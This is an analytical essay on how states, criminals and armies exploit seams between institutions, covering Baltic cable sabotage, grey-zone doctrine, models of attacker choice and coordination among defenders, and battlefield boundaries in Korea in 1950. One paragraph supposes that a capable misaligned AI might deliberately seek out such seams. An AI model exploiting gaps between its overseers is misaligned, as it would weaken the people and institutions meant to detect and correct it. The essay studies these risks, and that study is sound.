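# Hostile strategies that target the seams between institutions

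## What a seam between institutions is

A seam is a place where one institution's power, knowledge or duty ends and another's begins. States, armies and criminals have carried out hostile acts at seams, where the response is often slow, disputed or absent. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, sailing under the flag of the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres along the seabed outside Finland's territorial waters and damaged five cables. Finnish authorities contacted the ship after the first break, and the crew falsely told them that the anchors were secure. A Helsinki court later ruled that Finland could not try the ship's officers, but an appeal court ruled that it could (Johannes Ipsen, *Has the Eagle Landed?*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). LB.ua (2026) reported in late October that the officers had asked Finland's Supreme Court for leave to appeal, so the question of who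 may try them was still unsettled almost two years after the event.

Analysts of hostile state action already use the word "seam". In *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, Lucas, Kleberg and Black told the UK Parliament's Defence Committee that aggressors exploit defenders' "seams (between institutions and jurisdictions)". A jurisdiction is the area where a state's laws and courts have authority, and the *Eagle S* sailed along the edge of one.

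### Five kinds of seam

Seams weaken a response in different ways. In a *gap*, no institution that is able and willing to act has the legal power to do so. For example, neighbours want to tow away an abandoned van but have no right to, while the landowner, who has the right, lives abroad and ignores their letters. In an *overlap*, several institutions could act and each can leave it to the others, as when two flatmates smell gas and each assumes the other has phoned the gas company. A *threshold* is a level of severity at which responsibility passes from one institution to another, such as from police to army. If a school nurse has to call a doctor only once a fever reaches 39 degrees, a child at 38.8 can lie in the sickroom all afternoon without a doctor being called.

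In a *split view*, everyone knows who is in charge, but each institution sees only part of a pattern that would alarm anyone who saw all of it. For example, a patient gets the same painkiller from three doctors, each of whom sees only an ordinary prescription. In a *conflicting duty*, one of the defender's legal obligations limits its response to a threat it must also counter. For example, a shop has to keep its fire exit unlocked during opening hours, and shoplifters leave through it.

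It is useful to distinguish these kinds of seam because their remedies differ. New legal powers can close a gap, but they don't help with an overlap, where several bodies already have powers that none of them is using. A rule about who acts first would help more there. Shared records would expose the patient with three prescriptions. Lowering a threshold brings the doctor in sooner, but leaves a new range just below it where the doctor is still not involved. A conflicting duty is usually the most awkward to deal with because the duty protects somebody. A shop that bolts its fire exit reduces theft but risks trapping its customers in a fire. One incident can involve several kinds of seam. A cut cable may concern the police, the coast guard, the navy and the company that owns it, each with its own powers and partial information.

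Lucas and colleagues use "threshold" more broadly. They describe hostile states probing for the points at which the target notices an activity, suspects who is behind it, and retaliates. The line between police and army has most to do with retaliation. Noticing and suspecting depend on knowledge, and both can be delayed when each institution sees only part of the activity. This can also delay *attribution*, which means establishing, to a standard that permits a response, who carried out an act. A government may feel fairly sure of the culprit long before it can meet that standard.

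### Why states divide mandates

An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or treaty gives it. If dividing mandates gives attackers openings, why do states divide them?

Specialisation is the most obvious reason that seams exist between institutions. Lucas and colleagues argue that governments should assign each task to the department that can do it most effectively, and not assume that the armed forces will step in as "risk managers of last resort" whenever a hostile act disrupts ordinary life. The armed forces' main job is to be ready for war, and the same people and equipment cannot also guard every substation and investigate every fire.

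Some seams exist to protect civil liberties. An intelligence service that may secretly read people's messages, on suspicions too weak to hold up in court, becomes much more dangerous to the public if it can also arrest them. Many democracies therefore assign spying and policing to separate agencies and restrict what information they may share. These restrictions protect privacy, but they also mean the police may never learn what the intelligence service knows.

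Limits on the army at home follow from a similar worry. Soldiers train to defeat an enemy, while police are supposed to use as little force as they can on people who will later go before a court. A government that can send troops against any disorder can also send them against its opponents. The US National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) includes the separation in its definition of armed forces, which it describes as national defence or security forces "that are separate from law enforcement". Wherever the law separates the army from the police, there has to be a threshold at which a problem passes from the police to the army, and an attacker can try to stay below it.

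Sovereignty divides mandates between countries. No state wants foreign police making arrests in its towns, so each state's police stop at the border. The same bargain holds at sea, where a country that wants its merchant ships to pass foreign coasts without interference has to leave other countries' ships alone.

A seam is therefore often a side effect of something people want, and closing the seam means giving up some of what they want. There are exceptions, such as two agencies that can't search each other's records only because they bought their computers in different years, where nobody's liberty depends on the seam. But the trade-off explains why the usual advice is to make institutions cooperate rather than merge them. According to LBC, the UK Defence Committee concluded that threats of this sort usually need a response from across government, with the intelligence agencies, the police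 and the judiciary working alongside the military.

### Territorial sea, exclusive economic zone and flag state

At sea, the seams between states are lines on a chart. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over its *territorial sea*, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from its coast, though foreign ships have a right to pass through peacefully. The *exclusive economic zone* (EEZ) extends beyond that, up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from the coast. In the EEZ, the coastal state has rights over fish, oil and other resources but only limited powers over foreign ships. A ship's *flag state*, the country where it is registered, has primary jurisdiction over it there, as on the high seas. An expert interviewed by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that as governments currently interpret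 the convention, a coastal state has no automatic authority to board and search a foreign ship that it suspects of damaging cables in its EEZ. It needs the flag state's cooperation, which can come very slowly or not at all.

That looks like a gap, with the flag state as the absent landowner. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, drew this conclusion from the first *Eagle S* ruling, saying that with "a flag state that doesn't care", ships could go on breaking cables without consequences (Martin 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). Other lawyers think the gap is narrower. *Conventional jurisdictional approaches to protecting submarine cables and pipelines* concedes that the law has significant gaps but argues that coastal states can already apply their criminal law to deliberate damage if the cable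 or pipeline connects to their territory. If so, much depends on whether prosecutors can prove that the damage was deliberate.

### Grey zone and hybrid threat

Two terms dominate official writing about hostile acts short of war, and officials and scholars often confuse them. The US Congress required the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the American intelligence agencies, to write an agreed definition of the *grey zone*. The Council's lexicon places it between peaceful relations (diplomacy, trade and personal contact) and armed conflict. There, states and other actors use coercive or subversive means, violent or not, to gain at others' expense, either violating international norms or acting where none exist. The narrower term *grey-zone campaign* means a deliberate effort by a state, or by others on its behalf, that is intended to stay below the perceived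 threshold for direct armed conflict. The Council lists sabotage, cyber attacks, economic coercion and the manipulation of migrant flows among the possible activities.

The edges of this zone have always been hard to define. Popp and Canna (2016), in *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone*, asked four scholars to criticise an earlier definition, which a US military study team had written with Special Operations Command. That definition placed the grey zone above "ordinary competition" and below large-scale direct military conflict. Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University found the lower edge vague, since states also use coercion in ordinary competition. Christopher Paul of the RAND Corporation thought the upper edge was too high. He said an attacker wants to avoid any response proportionate to its gains, but will readily accept a diplomatic protest or weak sanctions. He also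 wanted the definition to include "intentionally" or "by design", because he thought the attacker first works out the defender's threshold and then stays below it.

Paul's upper limit for the grey zone suits the study of seams better than the military team's, because a response can fall short either when the harm was small or when nobody with the right powers was in a position to order a bigger one. Lucas and colleagues go further and include seams in their definition. They define grey-zone activities as coercive acts by a hostile state that fall below perceived thresholds for military action and cut across the responsibilities of different parts of government.

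A *hybrid threat* is the coordinated use of military and non-military means, often deniable, to harm a state without open war. *Into the Grey* (Skov, 2025) uses "hybrid" for the mix of methods and "grey zone" for the space between peace and war in which a rival uses some of them. The National Intelligence Council also distinguishes the grey zone from hybrid warfare. A state that pressed a territorial claim with patrol boats alone could be acting in the grey zone without using hybrid methods. Hybrid methods put particular strain on divided institutions because they involve so many of them. The Hybrid Centre of Excellence in Helsinki, which NATO and the EU jointly support, lists legal, economic, cyber, space and infrastructure matters among the affected domains, and no single ministry handles all of those. Scholars still dispute whether "hybrid" describes a strategy that anyone deliberately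 follows.

### Existing, helping and being chosen

If the definition of a grey-zone campaign includes intent, then calling a run of incidents a grey-zone campaign assumes something that an investigator would have to prove. A seam may exist without helping the attacker, and it may help an attacker who did not choose it for that reason. For example, a driver who speeds across a county boundary may escape the police without knowing that the boundary is there.

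We can mostly establish whether a seam existed by reading laws and mandates, although the *Eagle S* rulings show that judges can disagree about the same treaty. To judge whether the seam helped, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. In the *Eagle S* case, the limits on boarding in the EEZ did not prevent the ship's seizure, because the crew followed Finnish instructions to enter the territorial sea, where armed Finnish units took control. The officers benefited later, when the case against them collapsed and they left the country.

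Choice is much harder to establish, because it depends on the attacker's reasons. *Seam-seeking* means choosing where or how to act because a seam weakens the response there. British officials believe it happens. UK Defence Journal's *UK officials urge stronger deterrence against hybrid threats* reports that Paul Wyatt, a director general at the Ministry of Defence, told MPs in March 2025 that adversaries try to do harm in a way "they judge is below the Article 5 threshold", referring to NATO's mutual defence clause. This is a claim about other governments' thinking, which outsiders usually have to infer from conduct. Skov is more cautious and finds that operating in the grey zone does not always reflect a conscious decision.

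The distinction between looking for seams and stumbling into them also matters for artificial intelligence. A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The term describes only the system's aims, so a misaligned system may be too weak to do much harm. If human attackers have looked for seams and had more success as a result, there is some reason to expect a capable misaligned system to look for them too. If they mostly stumbled into seams, their history is evidence of how much harm a seam can let through, but little evidence of where such a system would act.

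Broken cables show how easily the claims are confused. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that incidents like that of the *Eagle S* are by design hard to attribute to a foreign state, yet "too frequent to be explained by coincidence". Neither point shows deliberate choice. An accident is also hard to attribute to a foreign state, since no state ordered it. On frequency, a 2024 presentation by a committee of the International Law Association, ILA (2024), noted that fishing and anchoring cause most damage to submarine cables and pipelines, and that few cases of intentional damage have been publicly verified. Martin describes a "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing ships that carry sanctioned Russian goods, and as the number of worn-out ships grows, more anchors could be dragged by accident. He also reports that officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas are increasingly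 confident that the breaks were accidental. They may be wrong, but for now the case for deliberate choice in the Baltic looks weak.

Even proof of intent would not settle whether someone targeted a seam. In November 2026 a Helsinki court convicted the captain and boatswain of another ship, the *Fitburg*, of aggravated sabotage after two telecommunications cables were damaged on 31 December 2025. The judges found that both men knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship sail on, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*. Both denied any crime and can still appeal. The finding does not explain why the damage happened in that stretch of water, since cables and merchant ships both cross the EEZ for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. The two men argued in court that Finland had no power to try them, but a defence lawyer can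 find a seam after the event even if the client did not know about it.

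## How an attacker chooses between divided defenders

An attacker who knows about a seam still has to decide whether to use it. Economists and criminologists usually describe such decisions with a formula that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) gives a version in which a crime becomes more likely when the chance of success times the benefits exceeds the chance of failure times the costs.

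### A simple choice model

Let *B* be the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds, *C* the cost of being stopped or punished, and *p* the chance of that happening. On average the attack is then worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*

and the attacker picks the place where this is highest, or does nothing if it is negative everywhere. Seams enter through *p*, which we can split into three chances:

*p* = *d* × *o* × *a*

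Here *d* is the chance that somebody detects the attack, *o* the chance that an institution then takes the case, and *a* the chance that this institution has the power to act. We multiply them because a response needs all three. A split view lowers *d*, an overlap lowers *o* and a gap lowers *a*.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 20, and the chance of detection is 0.8 everywhere. In a place with a clear owner, *o* and *a* are both 0.95, so *p* is about 0.72 and the attack is worth about −11.7. At a seam, *o* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, so *p* is 0.24 and the attack is worth +2.8. The attacker therefore avoids the owned place and attacks at the seam, even though the defenders are equally likely to notice an attack in either place.

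With these numbers, an attack is worthwhile whenever *p* is below one third. Better detection alone would not deter it, because even if the defenders noticed every attack, *p* would rise only to 0.30 and the attack would still be worth +1. Raising *o* to 0.95 would lower the attack's value to −1.4, and raising *a* to 0.95 instead would lower it to −3.7. The results depend on the numbers chosen, but *p* can never exceed *o* × *a*, however good detection is.

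The hijacking data include a close match to this case. In the late 1960s many hijackers diverted aircraft to Cuba, which did not yet treat hijacking as a crime. Everyone knew where the planes had gone, so the weakness was in *a*. Dugan and colleagues found that after Cuba passed a law against hijacking, attempts to divert planes there fell, and the estimated chance that such an attempt would succeed dropped from 0.86 to 0.50. Part of the drop in the chance of success follows from the definition of success, which excludes hijackers whom police arrest on landing. Governments also introduced several countermeasures within a few years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Many of these hijackers also wanted to get to Cuba regardless of its law on hijacking.

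### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game that gives one reason why *o* might be low when several institutions could take a case. Suppose that *n* agencies learn of an incident. Any of them can deal with it by taking on a burden *c*, in money, staff or political trouble, and if anyone does, every agency gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. Each agency would like another to do the work, but would rather do it itself than see nobody do it. An agency's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

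Now suppose that the agencies are alike and decide separately, and that each holds back with probability *q*. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agency that holds back gets *b* unless all the *n* − 1 others hold back too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, since otherwise every agency would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, which works out as

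(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what it gains each agency, the results are as follows.

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% |

A lone agency always acts, because *b* is larger than *c* and no other agency could act instead. Each additional agency makes it more likely that none will act, but the probability of this never reaches 20%, the ratio of cost to gain. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) derives the same limit for passers-by and an injured person. As the crowd grows, the probability of a rescue falls towards one minus the ratio of cost to benefit.

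A low cost ratio therefore cannot explain a very low *o*. With five agencies and a cost ratio of 0.2, *o* is still 0.87, which makes the value of the attack slightly negative in the invented seam above. For *o* to fall to 0.6, the burden of acting would have to be about half the benefit for each of the five agencies. That is more plausible when the evidence is thin and the suspect is a foreign government than in a case of van theft.

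Experiments support only half of the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experimenters find that each person volunteers less as the group grows, but they typically don't find that the group as a whole does worse. This also counts against the economist Mancur Olson's older and stronger claim, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. So we should expect agencies with overlapping responsibilities to be reluctant to act, but we can't assume that none of them will.

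The formula also depends on three assumptions that real governments often break: the agencies are identical, they can't coordinate, and none has been named the lead. If one agency has much more at stake than the rest, everyone may expect it to act. If the agencies can talk beforehand, they can agree that exactly one of them will act, and none then has a reason to deviate. A law that names a lead has the same effect without prior discussion, provided the lead has the staff and resolve to do its job.

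When agencies can watch each other, the decision becomes how long to wait before volunteering, in the hope that another will go first, as Weesie showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994). One of them may well act eventually, but an attacker who needs only a few hours can benefit from the delay.

### Whether extra guards help

Adding defenders might make security worse if agencies relax because others are present. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Ghaffarzadegan explains two of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Under "social shirking", guards make less effort because they believe others will do the work. In a "common-mode error", one fault disables everything at once. For example, a spare aircraft engine protects against engine failure but could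 itself catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard could be secretly working for the attackers.

Sagan illustrates shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone. Each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. In his reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that the 15% was an assumption and that nobody had published data on the real figure. He calculated that if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force does much better than in Sagan's version and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there well past fifteen guards. Bunn also suggested that numbers might improve individual effort, since guards are more likely to fight if they think they can win and may run away if they expect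 to be hopelessly outgunned.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer and found that infiltration made security fall as the force grew, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made infiltration worse. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but Bunn's objection supports the same conclusion. An extra agency at a seam probably adds less protection than its size suggests, though there is little reason to think it usually reduces protection.

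### Patrols that don't coordinate

Agencies that are willing to cooperate can also leave openings if they plan separately. Researchers study this with *security games*, in which defenders choose how often to patrol each target but randomize the schedule so that nobody can predict a given day. The attacker learns the odds and picks the best target. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013) asked in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* how much defenders lose when they share a goal but don't combine their schedules.

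The simplest example has three equally valuable targets in a row and two patrols. One patrol can cover the left or the middle target, the other the middle or the right. If the two plan together, they can avoid visiting the middle at the same time and cover each target two thirds of the time. If each randomises on its own, both sometimes visit the middle, and their best strategy covers each target about 62% of the time.

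That loss is small, but it can become arbitrarily large when targets differ in value. Suppose the middle target is so attractive that somebody must always guard it. Two patrols with a joint schedule can take turns there, so each outer target gets some cover. Without a joint schedule, one patrol has to stay in the middle permanently. The outer target that only that patrol could have reached is then never guarded, and an attacker who knows the patrols' schedules will strike there.

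Jiang and colleagues also simulated two patrol boats on a map of Boston's port. When the targets had similar values, the defenders lost almost nothing by planning independently, if they chose the best pair of independent schedules. When the values differed sharply, they lost up to about 30%. Losses reached about 70% when the agencies planned one after the other in the worst order, with each allowing for earlier plans but ignoring later ones. The team based those unequal values on the worst case in their proofs, so 70% should not be taken as typical. But they also assumed that the agencies shared a single goal, a generous assumption that could understate the losses.

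Lou and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, found that agencies that care mainly about their own targets often have an incentive to overprotect them, sometimes by a wide margin. A likely reason is that an attacker who finds one agency's targets well guarded may turn to a neighbour's, so guarding benefits the agency even when it achieves little for the country. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, examined whether a neutral coordinator could fix this by collecting every agency's priorities and recommending patrols. They proved that no such scheme can meet all their basic requirements at once, which include getting agencies to report their priorities honestly and to carry out the recommended patrols, although some schemes meet some of the requirements.

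### Whether attackers move

These models all assume that attackers compare their options and switch when one gets worse. Criminologists call this switching *displacement*, and airport security provides a well-known test of it. American airports introduced metal detectors in early 1973. The economist William Landes estimated that without the new security measures, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976 than the 11 that took place.

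*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders estimated that other attacks requiring similar planning replaced hijackings one for one. A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, summarised on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, combined five studies. In each period, tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant.

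A study by Dugan and colleagues complicates this apparently strong evidence that terrorists switch methods. It separated hijackers by motive and found that metal detectors and airport police reduced hijackings by other offenders but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. If terrorists never cut back on hijackings, they had nothing to replace, and the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation. The studies may conflict because they used different data and definitions. In any case, they concern changes in the method of attack, and don't show whether terrorists would also have moved to a place where two institutions were unsure who should respond.

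Crime prevention shifts ordinary crime elsewhere less than many people expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, with 574 observations of changes in crime elsewhere or in other kinds of crime. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell beyond what the measure was meant to protect. Where displacement occurred, the increase in crime was on average smaller than the original reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect, so the percentages are a rough guide. Most of these measures covered small areas, but *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas,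 also found that displacement was not common.

Whether we should expect hostile states to behave like the terrorists or like the burglars depends largely on how easily they can replace one kind of attack with another. Friehe and Miceli (2014), in *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location*, identify this as the main variable in deciding whether police should concentrate on some places. They find that when offenders can switch easily, concentrating is worthwhile only if the offence does more harm in one place than in another. An intelligence service with ships, hackers and money has many more substitutes than a burglar who knows one trade and one part of town, so the crime figures probably understate how readily it would move. The figures still give a reason not to assume that closing one seam will just send the same number of attacks to the next.

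### Linkage blindness

In the worked example, detection was the same everywhere, but it can also fail at a boundary, even when the police record every crime. *Linkage blindness* is the absence of communication between police forces that may be investigating related cases. Egger (1984) introduced the idea in *Working Definition of Serial Murder and the Reduction of Linkage Blindness*, and attributed the extent of serial murder in the United States partly to an almost total failure to share information about unsolved killings. Each force knew of a murder with no obvious motive, but none knew that it was part of a series.

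*Computerized Crime Linkage Systems*, by Bennell et al., recounts that the FBI set up ViCAP, a central database of violent crimes, in 1985 to deal with this problem. Egger had warned that its success would depend on local forces sending in their cases. Some of the same difficulties remain in Britain. The University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific serial offenders through crime linkage* (2024) reports that many analysts have no automated system and search thousands of records by hand.

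Crossing police boundaries seems to help offenders avoid arrest. Lammers and Bernasco (2013), in *Are mobile offenders less likely to be caught?*, found that serial offenders were less likely to be arrested the more police regions they offended in. Distance alone may matter less, since Dutch DNA records show that the crimes of arrested and unarrested serial offenders did not differ greatly in how far apart they were. Offenders who work in several regions may also be more careful in other ways, so the boundaries may not explain the whole effect. The finding also doesn't show that offenders cross boundaries in order to avoid arrest, and Egger described most serial murders as compulsive acts.

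### Where the model fails

The *p* in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. In the hijacking study, tighter passenger screening had no clear overall effect on new attempts, but the metal detectors and airport police introduced about 18 months later did have one. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers may not have noticed the screening. A disagreement between two ministries over who takes the lead is much harder to notice than a metal detector, so an attacker may not know to take it into account.

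Attackers can learn about an opening by watching others use it. Robert Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which Dugan and colleagues summarise, found that each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average and each successful hijacking for ransom led to two, while failed attempts led to none. One attacker may therefore find a seam by luck, and others may then choose it because they saw the attack work.

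The formula also counts being caught as a loss for the attacker. A terrorist who wants publicity or martyrdom may see capture or death as a small loss or even a gain, in which case a higher *p* would do little to deter the attack.

Habit also limits which targets an attacker compares. According to NSCR, a Dutch institute that studies crime, offenders tend to strike near places they have visited before, including places where they have already committed crimes. Offenders who choose only among familiar streets don't consider a better opportunity two towns away.

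Many offenders also lack the reach to exploit a distant seam. *Crime location choice* reports that internationally active offenders commit less than 5% of crimes in the Netherlands, and that cross-border crime is largely confined to the border regions of Limburg, North Brabant and Zeeland. An offender who crosses the border there may only be working close to home.

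## Attacks on the boundary between military units and commands

Armies teach their officers to look for the line where one enemy unit's ground ends and the next one's begins. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic manual, advises commanders to avoid enemy strengths ("surfaces") and send their forces through weak spots ("gaps"). Its examples of gaps include "a seam in an air defense umbrella" and "a boundary between two units". Soldiers use "gap" for any weak spot or stretch of empty ground, which is broader than a gap in legal powers.

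### Why the line between two units is weak

Suppose that two battalions, each of several hundred soldiers, hold neighbouring hills, with the boundary between them running along the valley. Each commander places his machine guns and plans his artillery fire mainly to protect his own hill. The valley is an overlap, because either commander could cover it and each may assume that the other is doing so. If soldiers come up the valley at night, the battalion that hears them first can't safely open fire, because they may be a patrol from the other hill. The battalions usually run separate radio networks, so a question about the patrol and its answer may both have to pass through the headquarters that commands both battalions.

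Troops have good reason to fear hitting friendly forces. *The X Corps Advances to the Yalu*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the Korean War, describes South Korean troops arriving in the dark on 20 November 1950 to relieve an American company. Each group mistook the other for the enemy, and the shooting wounded five South Koreans.

Requests for outside help can take even longer. In the same campaign, an air force centre in Seoul assigned missions to the Marine aircraft that supported X Corps, an American-led force on the other side of the peninsula. The corps commander, Major General Edward Almond, objected that a battle could change drastically within an hour or two. On 4 November the air force agreed to let the Marine air wing handle his requests directly.

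An attacker who breaks in at a boundary exposes a flank of each unit. If one unit pulls back, the other may have to follow even if it has not been attacked. US Army doctrine therefore warns commanders not to draw a boundary down the middle of a likely enemy approach, and neighbouring units arrange points where their patrols will meet.

How vulnerable a boundary is depends largely on how far up the chain of command the two units' common superior sits. Two companies in the same battalion share a commander who may be able to see both. In November 1950, the two halves of the United Nations ground force in North Korea had no common commander closer than Tokyo.

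### Korea, November 1950

By then the UN forces, most of them South Korean and American, had driven the North Korean army far north towards the Chinese border. Lieutenant General Walton Walker's Eighth Army advanced in the west and Almond's X Corps in the east, and each answered separately to General Douglas MacArthur. The mountains between them had hardly any roads. The gap was 20 miles (32 kilometres) wide at its narrowest point, or about 50 miles by track, and much wider further north. *The Threshold of Victory*, another official army history, quotes a letter of 15 November in which the commander of the Marine division on X Corps' left complained that his flank was "wide open", with no Eighth Army unit within eighty miles.

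MacArthur worried less about the gap between Eighth Army and X Corps than Walker's staff did. He believed that the mountains made a continuous line impossible and that the enemy couldn't mount serious operations in them. The terrain was also his main reason for having two commands. The two sides kept in touch by radio, and a liaison officer flew from X Corps to Eighth Army and back every day. On 7 November an Eighth Army patrol reached the village on the boundary where the two sides had agreed to meet, but found nobody there, because the nearest marines were 30 miles away and guerrillas held the country in between. Craters and boulders stopped another patrol a few days later.

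Plans for the two commands also went through MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo. On 10 November MacArthur's operations chief wrote to Almond that X Corps should be ready to help Walker's coming offensive. Almond replied on the 14th that the only usable roads to the west came out behind Walker's front line, and that he could help most by continuing north. MacArthur then told him to plan a westward attack from further north. Almond did not launch it until 27 November, two days after the Chinese struck Eighth Army.

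Chinese troops had first entered the fighting in late October and broken off contact on 6 November. In mid-November about 300,000 of them faced the UN forces, roughly 180,000 opposite Eighth Army and 120,000 opposite X Corps. Eighth Army estimated the total at around 60,000. Chinese deception contributed to this underestimate. The U.S. Army's *The Big Question* explains that Chinese units used code names, so American analysts thought the "54th Unit" that prisoners mentioned was a small detachment. It was the 38th Army, and a Chinese army normally had three divisions of about 10,000 men each.

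Eighth Army and X Corps each appear to have seen only part of the movements of another Chinese force, the 42nd Army. It had been facing X Corps near the Changjin Reservoir, but in mid-November it moved south-west across the boundary towards Eighth Army's right flank, while fresh Chinese troops took its place. Eighth Army received its first report of a prisoner from the 42nd on 13 November. Five days later, X Corps' intelligence officer reported that the enemy in front of him was "once again withdrawing to the north".

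The boundary was only partly to blame. MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo received reports from both sides of it, but information was also getting lost between two offices there. On 17 November MacArthur's intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, told Washington that the Chinese might shift sideways from the reservoir and attack the space between the two commands. He was broadly right, but the plan didn't change. MacArthur's planners weren't using Willoughby's troop estimates, either. On 11 November he estimated that there were 76,800 Chinese troops in Korea, and the next day the planners assumed that 25,500 faced the two commands.

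Eighth Army began its offensive on 24 November with three corps side by side. The South Korean II Corps, with three divisions, held the right end of the line, next to the empty mountains. The Chinese attacked on the night of the 25th. *The Advance to Contact*, a chapter from the next volume of the army's history, describes how two Chinese regiments infiltrated the South Korean front, at the centre of the 7th Division and at the boundary between the 7th and 8th Divisions. A third went round the far right and broke through the troops guarding the flank. By late the next morning Chinese soldiers had blocked the corps' main supply road at Tokch'on, ten miles to the south, and around noon the whole corps front collapsed. The neighbouring American regiment, the 38th Infantry, had to work out from scraps of information that it was becoming the army's right flank.

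The Chinese also got through smaller gaps. The US 2nd Division had left half a mile undefended between two of its regiments, and a Chinese column passed through and overran a battalion's command post. Elsewhere in the division, the Chinese attacked the boundary between two battalions of the 38th Regiment.

#### Did the Chinese aim at the boundary?

According to the U.S. Army's history, Chinese forces crushed the South Korean corps at the end of Eighth Army's line and rolled up the flank from there. They did not use the wide space between Eighth Army and X Corps for any large or decisive operation, although many people have claimed that they won by exploiting it. The regiment that went round the far right is a small, partial exception.

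The division of command may still have helped the Chinese. The South Koreans had no force on their right that could come to their aid, and the planned attack by X Corps came too late. But a single commander would have faced the same mountains. When Eighth Army and X Corps later formed a continuous line under Walker's headquarters, it ran further south, where the roads were much better.

The Chinese commanders' intentions are harder to establish. According to *The Advance to Contact*, Li T'ien-yu, who commanded the Chinese army group in the west, aimed his main attack at the centre of Eighth Army, particularly the US 2nd Division. The attack on the South Koreans was secondary, and Li planned to envelop Eighth Army from the east once it had succeeded. If this is right, the most damaging part of the battle resulted partly from the Chinese reinforcing success.

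The Chinese had beaten the South Korean corps in the same area a month earlier, which gave them a reason to attack it that had nothing to do with decisions made in Tokyo. The Chinese general Hong Xuezhi later recalled that Mao Zedong sent a cable in the first days of the intervention, advising them to isolate one South Korean division and fight the others that came to rescue it. *Chinese People's Volunteers in the Korean War*, which recounts this, treats it as debatable whether Mao sent such prescient instructions. Either way, the advice would have made sense however the Americans had arranged their command.

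The attacks on the smaller boundaries look more deliberate. When the South Koreans advanced on 24 November, they gained no ground against two enemy battalions dug in near the boundary between the 7th and 8th Divisions, where Chinese troops broke through a day later. But the way Chinese columns moved could also explain much of this pattern. They followed valley trails in the dark, and a column that keeps going wherever it meets no fire will tend to end up between units. The U.S. Marine Corps's *Warfighting* recommends something similar, telling commanders to search constantly for openings and shift their main effort to whichever unit finds one. An attacker who works this way can find many boundaries without knowing beforehand where they are.

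Walker's response supports the idea that it matters how far up the chain of command two units' common superior sits. On the evening of 27 November he redrew the boundaries inside his own army. He made one American corps responsible for the broken South Korean sector and gave it another division to help block the roads from the east. The following morning he ordered a withdrawal. He had the authority to do all this himself, but it still took two days, partly because his staff had been slow to recognise a major offensive. A decision covering both his command and Almond's had to come from MacArthur, who called the two men to Tokyo on the evening of the 28th and, according to an official history in the Navy Department Library, authorised both to withdraw. By 1 December Eighth Army had fallen back twenty miles, and *Redeployment South* lists only four of its forward divisions and two British brigades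 as still intact.

### Leyte Gulf and El Alamein

At Leyte Gulf in the Philippines in October 1944, a divided American command let a Japanese fleet through, although the Japanese had not based their plan on the division. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast carriers and newest battleships, answered to Admiral Chester Nimitz in Hawaii. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet, which protected the American landing, answered to General Douglas MacArthur. The two fleets had no common commander below the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington.

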